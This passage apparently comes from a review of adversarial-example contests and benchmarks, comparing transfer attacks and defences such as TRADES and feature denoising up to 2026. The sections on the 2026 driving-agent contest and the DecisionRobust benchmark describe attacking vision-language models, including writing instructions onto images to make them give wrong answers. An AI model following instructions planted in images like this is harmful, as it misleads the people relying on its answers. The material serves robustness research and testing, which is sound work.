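Momentum, input diversity and multiple surrogates all still help. Smoothing helps against the two defences that clean the image but weakens attacks on transformers. This supports the view that smoothing succeeded in 2018 largely because it got through defences such as the denoiser.

The last column barely changes from one contest technique to the next. The success rate counts every wrong label, including mistakes the model makes without an attack, and such mistakes probably make up most of the 40%. None of the contest techniques raised this network's error rate much when the surrogate was an ordinary network.

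The newer attacks are much stronger, partly because they do more computation per step. MEF searches for a region where nearby images also mislead the surrogate, and OPS combines gradients from many randomly altered copies of the image. Wang and colleagues fixed the number of steps but not the number of gradients per step, so the attacks they compared did not use equal computing time. OPS might have lost some of its advantage under CAAD's limit of one second per image.

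Newer attacks are not always better. AI-FGTM, which adjusts both the momentum and the step size, averaged 21.4% on the transformers, slightly below plain momentum. Wang and colleagues attribute such cases to unfair comparisons in the original papers.

For ensembles, they call simple averaging over surrogates "suboptimal" and recommend four methods that adjust the weights or gradients. On the transformers, however, three of the four score between 54.1% and 55.3%, about the same as simple averaging, and the fourth scores 39.7%. Sampling many variants of a surrogate raised the score to 71.0%.

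The greatest change since 2017 is in targeted attacks, which TSAIL had found did not transfer at all. The best method on ordinary networks was L2T, which learns what image transformations to combine. With 300 steps on one ResNet-50, it produced the chosen label in 73.7% of attempts against the four transformers, but in 0.2% against the adversarially trained network.

The contests contributed more here than to label-only attacks. Wang and colleagues use the momentum method as the default base for most of the attacks they test. Its inventors had made it famous by winning in 2017. Smoothing began as a contestant's technique, and input diversity came from a former contestant, although he published it before CAAD. Other ideas developed in parallel with the contests. *Meta Gradient Adversarial Attack* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) repeatedly draws several surrogates at random, attacks some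 of them and treats another as the unknown target. AdvRandom, from the same year, separates surrogates from validation networks for similar reasons.

### From classifiers to driving assistants: the CVPR contest of 2026

*Technical Report on the CVPR 2026@AdvML Workshop Challenge* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest whose targets were vision-language agents for driving, rather than the classifiers attacked at CVPR in earlier years. These agents are models that answer written questions about traffic scenes. The organisers call them VLAs, an abbreviation that more often means vision-language-action models, which control a vehicle or robot directly. The organisers included Dawn Song, who had helped direct CAAD, and Yinpeng Dong, who had helped run the white-box contest of 2021.

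Each scene had pictures from six cameras and a list of questions, such as whether a collision was likely. Entrants could alter the pictures and add text after a question. A language model gave each answer a mark G from 0 to 100 for correctness, and the attack's score for that question was

$$(100 - G) \times \bar{S} \times 0.99^{\,n}$$

S̄ is the average similarity between the original and altered pictures, from 0 to 1, and n is the number of characters added to the question. There was no perturbation budget. An attack on the pictures alone that lowers the mark to 20 with a similarity of 0.9 scores 72. Adding 30 characters would limit the score to 67, even if the mark fell to 0. Several leading teams therefore did not alter the questions.

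Twenty-one of the 54 teams reached the second phase. The first phase used one known model, DriveLM-Agent, and the top 20 scores ranged from 38.38 to 56.81. The second phase used new scenes and averaged the scores on DriveLM-Agent and a hidden model, Dolphins.

| Team | Phase 1 rank | Phase 1 score | Final rank | Phase 2 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR-CAS | 5 | 52.02 | 1 | 76.63 |
| team_tong | 18 | 40.87 | 2 | 75.93 |
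| WZBC_AbeLiuXL | 4 | 53.92 | 3 | 71.19 |
| JNU_AdvML | 3 | 56.13 | 4 | 69.26 |
| team_hymeng | 1 | 56.81 | 5 | 60.63 |

The final ranking leaves out two teams that sent no technical report, one of which had scored 72.32.

The higher scores do not show that transfer was easy. Half of each score still came from the known model, DriveLM-Agent, and teams had improved against it. Even with a perfect 100 on the hidden model, team_tong must have scored at least 51.9 on DriveLM-Agent, 11 points more than in the first phase. The formula also gives points for questions that a model would have got wrong without an attack, so a weak hidden model raises every team's score. The change in team rankings is better evidence that the hidden model mattered, although the new scenes may also have contributed.

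The entries drew on momentum, input diversity and smoothed gradients, which had spread from the earlier contests. But the winning team, MR-CAS, used a much simpler method, blurring parts of the pictures and adding written characters as distractions. The first-phase leader, team_hymeng, wrote short phrases across all six camera views.

### Weak transfer in DecisionRobust

The older techniques did less well in *DecisionRobust*, an October 2026 benchmark by Lan, Liu and colleagues. The benchmark tested models that take an instruction and an image or text and return a choice, a yes-or-no judgment or a score. For the image attacks, the researchers combined momentum with random resizing and padding, took 200 steps on three surrogate models, and limited the perturbation to 8/255. They made one altered image for each of 160 questions and counted only questions that a model had answered correctly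 before the attack.

An attack's success counted only if two other AI models, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 5, both answered correctly from the altered picture. This was a check that the picture still supported the right answer.

| Model | Role | Wrong answers | Wrong answers that passed the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual-Jev-4B | Surrogate | 82.8% | 64.5% |
| Imajev-4B | Surrogate | 77.7% | 62.8% |
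| Jev-Omni | Surrogate | 72.3% | 56.3% |
| OneJev-4B | Transfer target | 39.8% | 32.4% |
| NeoHorse-Jev-4B | Transfer target | 20.0% | 11.7% |
| StandardOne-3B | Transfer target | 10.9% | 8.9% |
| StandardOne-8B | Transfer target | 7.0% | 6.2% |

These rates are far below those of the best attacks on classifiers. Several differences could explain the gap, including how closely the target resembles the surrogates. The same pictures, with the same budget and check, succeeded five times as often on OneJev-4B as on StandardOne-8B. Resemblance may also explain why the CLIP-based attack in *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* succeeded against commercial image services.

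The perturbation limits also differed. That attack and Wang and colleagues' tests allowed 16/255, twice the limit in DecisionRobust, and the driving contest had no fixed limit. No study here varied only the limit, so how much it contributed to the gap is unknown.

The definition of success matters too, but it can't explain most of the gap. Even without the check, three of the four transfer targets gave wrong answers 20% of the time or less. The check may also be too strict for the most transferable attacks, because the benchmark rejects any picture that fools GPT-5 mini or Claude Sonnet 5 in addition to the target, even if a person would have no trouble with it.

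Writing text on the image worked much better than optimised pixel changes, as it had for MR-CAS. When Lan and colleagues wrote instructions on the image to choose a wrong answer, StandardOne-8B gave a wrong answer that passed the check in 49.2% of cases, compared with 6.2% for the optimised changes. The comparison favours the text, because they tried 48 combinations of wording, position and size for each question and counted a success if any of them worked. But an attacker can also try many versions, and doesn't need a surrogate model.

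## The winning defences tested outside the contests, 2019 to 2026

A defence can be said to have survived if it keeps most of its reported robust accuracy under stronger attacks by other researchers that use the same perturbation budget and the same kind of images. Whether it survived may differ for the submitted model, its training method and its contest score. A training method can produce many networks, so a good result on another dataset supports the method but is only weak evidence about the contest entry. A contest score depends on who entered and can collapse against stronger opponents, as the guided denoiser's did between 2017 and 2018.

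TRADES, Petuum-CMU's method, is still used as a training method. Feature denoising is harder to judge, because its inventors measured its white-box robustness with attacks aimed at random target labels.

### Why the choice of target matters

Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, tested defences in three ways. With z_y for the logit of the correct class, the attacks work like this:

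- A random-target attack draws one wrong class r and tries to raise z_r − z_y.
- An untargeted attack tries to raise max z_i − z_y, where the maximum is over all wrong classes i. It therefore pushes whichever wrong class is ahead at that moment.
- A multi-targeted attack aims at every wrong class in turn and succeeds if any of these attempts does.

Suppose a network gives a photograph logits of 12 for tabby cat, which is correct, 11 for tiger cat and 2 for fire engine. An untargeted attack only has to close the one-point gap between tabby cat and tiger cat, while an attack randomly assigned fire engine as its target has to close a gap of ten. ImageNet has 999 wrong classes for each image, so a random target rarely has a logit close to that of the correct class.

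Trying many target classes can also work better than an untargeted attack, because the wrong class that scores highest early on may not be one the attack can push the model into predicting. Croce and Hein compared an untargeted version of Auto-PGD with one that targeted the nine most likely wrong classes in turn. On CIFAR and ImageNet models, the targeted version gave lower robust accuracy in 35 of 36 cases.

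Random targets make some sense on ImageNet, where mistaking one kind of cat for another does little harm. But someone who reads that a model has 43% robust accuracy will probably assume that no attack within the budget can push accuracy much lower, and a random-target test doesn't show that. Even Qin and colleagues' ImageNet figures may be too high, because they stopped at untargeted attacks there. Trying all the wrong classes could take several days on 50 GPUs.

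### TRADES and JeromeR's method on CIFAR-10

Petuum-CMU's entry was an ensemble for Tiny ImageNet, and there appears to be no outside test of it. The best evidence on TRADES comes from a single network that its inventors trained on CIFAR-10. The table compares reported robust accuracy with the accuracy Croce and Hein measured using AutoAttack, their ensemble of four attacks. The attacks could change each image by about 8 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale, except for JeromeR's method, where the limit was an L2 distance of 0.5 with pixel values scaled to between 0 and 1.

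| Defence | Reported | AutoAttack | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 56.4% | 53.1% | 94% |
| PGD adversarial training | 47.0% | 44.0% | 94% |
| JeromeR's method | 67.6% | 66.4% | 98% |
| Adversarial interpolation training | 68.7% | 36.5% | 53% |
| k-winners-take-all | 52.4% | 18.5% | 35% |

The bottom two rows are defences from outside the contests, and they show how unreliable a reported figure can be. TRADES, however, lost only 3.35 points. Its remaining robustness doesn't look like gradient masking, because Square Attack, which uses no gradients, left the network with 59.4% accuracy, while the best gradient attack left it with 53.1%. On the k-winners-take-all model, Square Attack did far more damage than any gradient attack.

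Qin and colleagues' multi-targeted attack reduced the same TRADES network's robust accuracy to 52.58%, half a percentage point below AutoAttack's figure. Part of that difference may come from the budget, which was 8 in their test and about 7.9 in AutoAttack's. On handwritten digits, with a much larger budget, AutoAttack lowered a TRADES network's robust accuracy from the reported 95.6% to about 92.8%.

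JeromeR's method, which trains on the nearest adversarial example, lost hardly anything. But the team's own experiments had not settled whether it beats ordinary adversarial training when both use L2 distance. Croce and Hein's list includes an L2 network from the Robustness library, a public toolkit for ordinary adversarial training. That network had 69.2% accuracy under AutoAttack and was also more accurate on clean images. The two networks differ in design, but the comparison shows no sign of an advantage for JeromeR's method.

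A defence that withstands the image changes it was designed for can still fail against others. *Functional Adversarial Attacks* (2019) describes an attack that applies one smooth change to all the colours in an image. TRADES was the best defence against almost every attack in those tests, yet its accuracy fell to 5.7% when the attack combined colour changes with small distortions of shape and ordinary pixel changes. The inventors' claim covered only pixel changes up to a fixed size, so this result doesn't contradict it.

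### TRADES on today's leaderboard

In April 2026, RobustBench ranked TRADES 67th of 99 entries for CIFAR-10 with an L-infinity budget of 8/255. The lowest-ranked entry was an undefended network.

| Entry | Rank | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader, with 300 million generated images | 1 | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| Small network, with 100 million generated images | 37 | 87.4% | 58.5% |
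| Best with TRADES's network design and no additional images | 39 | 85.3% | 58.0% |
| TRADES | 67 | 84.9% | 53.1% |
| PGD adversarial training | 79 | 87.1% | 44.0% |

The leader is 20.6 points more robust than TRADES. Only about five of those points seem to come from better training of the same network on the same photographs. Most of the rest probably comes from larger networks and training images made by generative models. The entry in 37th place, a PreActResNet-18, is much smaller than the TRADES network but beats it by more than five points.

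Researchers still use TRADES itself. For example, *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) describes using it, with a weight of 5 and a budget of 4/255, to train networks to rely less on patterns that a small change can reverse. The study uses TRADES to find out how much accuracy depends on such patterns, not to protect the networks from attacks.

### TRADES and PGD training on equal terms

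The nine-point gap between TRADES and PGD adversarial training on RobustBench almost exactly matches the one in the original papers. But it overstates the benefit of the TRADES loss, because the two networks also differ in other parts of their training. Qin and colleagues retrained both methods on one network design, with a learning rate schedule similar to the one used for TRADES. They tried both ReLU, the usual activation function that a network applies to its intermediate values, and softplus, a smoother version of ReLU.

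| Activation | Training | Clean | Untargeted attack | Multi-targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | PGD | 85.6% | 52.3% | 46.9% |
| ReLU | TRADES | 86.3% | 51.8% | 50.8% |
| Softplus | PGD | 85.3% | 55.3% | 49.8% |
| Softplus | TRADES | 88.1% | 51.7% | 50.5% |

Under the strongest attack, TRADES leads by 3.9 points with ReLU and by 0.7 with softplus. Much of the original gap therefore came from something other than the loss, and Qin and colleagues attribute it mainly to the learning rate schedule. With softplus, TRADES is also 2.8 points more accurate on clean images, so it still has the better balance of accuracy and robustness.

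PGD training gives higher robust accuracy than TRADES in both pairs under the untargeted attack, but lower when the attack tries every class. Switching to the second attack lowers robust accuracy by about five and a half points for the PGD networks and only about one for the TRADES networks, so a contest that used only untargeted attacks could have picked the wrong winner.

The order can also depend on the budget. In 2020, Dong, Fu and colleagues, in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification*, plotted accuracy against the budget for the published CIFAR-10 networks. TRADES was ahead at a budget of about 13 but behind at about 38, so they recommend comparing whole curves. The left part of the curve probably matters more, though, because a change of 38 is very large on such small pictures.

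How well TRADES works on large photographs is less clear. Qin and colleagues also tried it on ImageNet with a perturbation budget of 4/255, but left it out of their comparison because they could not get competitive results.

### Training runs that mask gradients

The published network's good result doesn't guarantee the same for every network trained with TRADES. Like adversarial logit pairing, TRADES penalises the difference between a network's outputs on clean and attacked images. A network can lower that penalty by becoming robust, or by making its loss so uneven that the training attack no longer finds the images where the outputs differ.

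Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, found that the second outcome does occur. They worked mainly with CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and repeated the training with different random seeds. Two runs with identical settings ended like this:

| Run | Clean | PGD, 10 steps | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 53.6% | 24.4% | 24.3% | 20.3% |
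| Unstable | 55.9% | 28.7% | 12.2% | 10.4% |

The unstable run scores better on clean images and under PGD, so a researcher who used PGD to choose between the two networks would pick the one that is half as robust. Square Attack reveals the problem because it lowers accuracy more than PGD does, even though it doesn't use gradients.

Li and colleagues called a run unstable if its accuracy under PGD was at least 8 points higher than under Square Attack. The table shows how many of ten runs were unstable, by the weight on the stability term and by batch size (the number of images in each training step).

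| Weight | Batch of 128 | Batch of 256 | Batch of 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

To find the moment when a run goes wrong, they measured how far the attack was from finishing its job. If an attack stops at the image x_k, the measure is

$$\mathrm{FOSC}(x_k) = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \big\langle x + \delta - x_k,\; \nabla J(x_k) \big\rangle$$

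The measure is the largest further rise in the loss J that the gradient at x_k predicts for any image within the budget. It is zero if every pixel value has already moved as far as it can in the direction of its gradient. In unstable runs the measure jumped suddenly, while accuracy under PGD hardly changed. In some epochs where this happened, the network labelled the attacked training images more accurately than the clean ones, which suggests it had adapted to the attack used in training. Some runs later recovered without help. Li and colleagues propose adding random noise to the training images whenever the measure passes a threshold.

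A weight of 6 rarely caused instability, and more classes made it more likely. Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes, so Petuum-CMU's networks could have had this problem, especially if the team used a low weight. The organisers' white-box retest doesn't show whether they did, because its small gains could mean either masked gradients or just modest robustness.

### Feature denoising under untargeted attacks

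Facebook released its feature denoising networks, so outside researchers could test them directly. Xie and four co-authors had reported 55.7% accuracy after ten PGD steps and 42.6% after 2,000, with a perturbation budget of 16 and random target labels. This attack was easy, but they were following the protocol that the inventors of adversarial logit pairing had used.

Qin and colleagues attacked the released ResNet-152 networks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They also retrained the same designs for a budget of 4 and compared them with local linearisation, their own method. It penalises a network if its loss near an image departs from a straight line. In the table, robust accuracy is measured under the untargeted attack, and the last column gives the share of images for which a random-target attack produced its chosen label.

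| Training | Budget | Clean | Robust accuracy | Random-target success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training only | 16 | 64.1% | 6.3% | 40.0% |
| With denoising blocks | 16 | 66.8% | 7.5% | 38.0% |
| Local linearisation | 16 | 51.2% | 6.1% | 43.8% |
| Adversarial training only | 4 | 69.2% | 39.7% | 0.5% |
| With denoising blocks | 4 | 69.7% | 38.9% | 0.4% |
| Local linearisation | 4 | 72.7% | 47.0% | 0.4% |

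With a budget of 16, the feature denoising network classified 7.5% of the images correctly under untargeted attack. The success rate of an attack with random targets can say little about accuracy under untargeted attack. With a budget of 4, the random-target attack almost never produced its target label, but the untargeted attack lowered the denoising network's accuracy from 69.7% to 38.9%.

No method in the comparison reached 8%, so the 7.5% is not a weakness specific to feature denoising. The contest allowed a budget of 32, but Qin and colleagues suspect that even 16 is too large for ImageNet. In the attacked images, they saw parts of objects from other classes laid over the original, so the changes were no longer imperceptible.

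### Stronger attacks with random targets

Hongjun Wang's group tested the original claim more fairly in *A Hamiltonian Monte Carlo Method for Probabilistic Adversarial Attack and Learning*, keeping the random targets but improving the attack. The group also tried this attack on commercial face recognition. The table gives white-box success rates with a budget of 16. The ResNeXt-101 has the same design as the winning CAAD entry.

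| Network | PGD, 10 steps | New attack, 10 steps | PGD, 100 steps | New attack, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152, no blocks | 5.48% | 17.29% | 31.04% | 35.07% |
| ResNet-152 with blocks | 4.93% | 14.69% | 27.65% | 31.52% |
| ResNeXt-101 with blocks | 5.00% | 17.54% | 31.56% | 36.36% |

On the ResNeXt-101, the new attack succeeded 3.5 times as often as PGD after ten steps, but only 1.15 times as often after 100. It mostly succeeded on the same images in fewer steps. Adding momentum to PGD, which had helped many transfer attacks, lowered its success rate on this network to 23.78% after 100 steps.

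These rates measure how often an attack reached a chosen label, so they can't be subtracted directly from Xie's accuracy figures. The ResNet-152 with blocks had 45.5% accuracy after 100 PGD steps, and the new attack reached its target on an additional 3.9% of the images compared with PGD. Even if the network had labelled all of those images correctly under PGD, its accuracy would fall only to about 42% by this rough calculation.

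So the claim about random targets has largely held, and feature denoising has survived under the conditions its inventors set. Those conditions were narrow, though, and 42.6% greatly overstates the network's robustness to any attack with a budget of 16. The contest score of 50.6% overstates it even more, because the attackers had no access to the network, a protection that ended when the network was released.

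### What the denoising blocks add

The outside results also support the view that most of the robustness came from adversarial training rather than the blocks. In Wang's tests, the blocks lowered the new attack's success on ResNet-152 by about three points. In Qin's, they raised robust accuracy by 1.2 points with a budget of 16 and lowered it by 0.8 points with a budget of 4. Qin's differences amount to 12 and 8 of the 1,000 photographs, so they could easily be chance.

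Zhang and colleagues had suggested combining TRADES with feature denoising. The results with a budget of 4 make a large gain look unlikely, at least for smaller perturbations. With that budget, local linearisation was 7.3 points ahead of adversarial training alone and 8.1 points ahead of the version with denoising blocks. Its training took 7 hours on 128 cores of Google's TPU chips, while adversarial training took 36 hours. The inventors of local linearisation made this comparison and trained the competing networks themselves, but their CIFAR-10 model was the only one of 49 for which AutoAttack did not find a lower robust accuracy than reported.

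### The same methods as targets in 2021

Entrants in the white-box contest at CVPR 2021 attacked a TRADES network in the first stage and a feature denoising network in the later ones. Dong and colleagues published only each attack's average over all 15 models, so the results don't show how either defence did. Separate results for each model could have made the contest the most thorough outside test of both defences.

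The winning attack scored 52.53 in the first stage, so the 15 known models had an average robust accuracy of about 47.5%. TRADES, with 53.1% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, would be somewhat above that average, but the comparison is loose because the contest used only 1,000 images from each dataset and included two ImageNet models.

The organisers later set up ARES-Bench, a public benchmark with the contest's five best attacks and three standard attacks of 100 steps each. Researchers can submit attacks and defences to it.

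### Defences that process the image or add randomness

White-box attacks reduced the accuracy of the two leading defences of 2017, the guided denoiser and random resizing, to 0% within months, and neither has survived by the standard used here. The 2020 benchmark by Dong and colleagues tested related defences under several kinds of attack, and the table gives their accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. JPEG compression represents defences that process the image. Random self-ensemble adds noise inside the network and averages its predictions. NES and NAttack are attacks that query the model for its confidence scores, up to 20,000 times per image.

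| Defence | Clean | White-box | Transfer | NES | NAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.6% | 0.0% | 70.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| JPEG compression | 80.9% | 3.2% | 58.9% | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Random self-ensemble | 86.1% | 23.5% | 60.0% | 79.7% | 48.6% |
| PGD adversarial training | 87.3% | 48.3% | 70.2% | 65.5% | 48.6% |
| TRADES | 84.9% | 56.8% | 72.2% | 66.7% | 55.8% |

The attacks in the white-box and transfer columns use plain iterative steps and are weaker than AutoAttack. JPEG compression offers almost no protection against an attacker who can see the model or query it. TRADES is the most robust in every column except NES, where the random defence is far ahead.

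NES estimates a gradient from many noisy outputs, and the model's randomness makes the estimate unreliable. NAttack, which instead searches for a distribution of adversarial images, reduced the same defence to 48.6%. The protection therefore depends heavily on which query attack the adversary uses.

On ImageNet, random resizing and another randomised defence had the highest accuracy in most of the tests with query attacks. The label-only attacks in those tests included the evolutionary search that csy530216 had used in 2018. Random resizing might well have done well in the Adversarial Vision Challenge if the rules had not banned randomness. However, Dong and colleagues did not adapt the query attacks to random models, and a contestant who knew about the randomness would have tried to.

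In the transfer column, the undefended network kept 70.3%, about the same as the network with PGD adversarial training. The surrogate for both was the TRADES network, and attacks made on very robust surrogates transfer poorly to ordinary targets. An attacker with an ordinary surrogate would probably have fooled the undefended network much more often. The ranking of defences in a transfer-based contest can therefore depend on which surrogates the attackers happened to have.

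Several contest entries appear never to have been tested outside the contests, including Wilson's ensemble with mutual training, JeromeR's Tiny ImageNet network, TSAIL's defence, which came second in CAAD 2018, and the two-bit defence that came third there. The closest substitute for a test of the two-bit defence is Dong's benchmark of a bit-reduction defence, which ran on an ordinary Inception v3 and lowered its clean accuracy from 78.0% to 61.8%. Sharma's team had put adversarially trained networks behind its filter, so the result doesn't apply directly to the team's defence.

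### The price on clean images

Adversarial training makes a network less accurate on unaltered images. The feature denoising ResNet-152 labelled 65.30% of unaltered ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 78.91% for a plain ResNet-152 with ordinary training.

Training for a smaller budget reduces the loss of clean accuracy but doesn't eliminate it. Qin and colleagues' version for a budget of 4 had a clean accuracy of 69.7% on their 1,000 photographs. In Wang's tests, PGD training for the same budget lowered a ResNet-50's clean accuracy from 75.3% to 64.0% and took 8,928 minutes, about six times as long as ordinary training.

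On CIFAR-10, defended networks trained with enough data and computation now lose almost no accuracy on clean images. RobustBench lists clean accuracy of 94.8% for its ordinary network, 84.9% for TRADES and 93.7% for the current leader. ImageNet has a hundred times as many classes and much larger images, so the same approach may need far more data and computation there.

### Deployed systems

None of these studies examined a commercial product, so they don't show whether companies use adversarial training in their vision systems. Attacks on commercial services give some indirect evidence. The label-only DPAttack of 2026 fooled four image-labelling services more often, and with far fewer queries, than it fooled an adversarially trained ImageNet network.

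The services probably had no strong adversarial training against changes of that size. The evidence for this is weak because the services use different labels from ImageNet and may have had other protections that failed. But adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean images, which would give a company a plausible reason to do without it if few of its customers send adversarial images.
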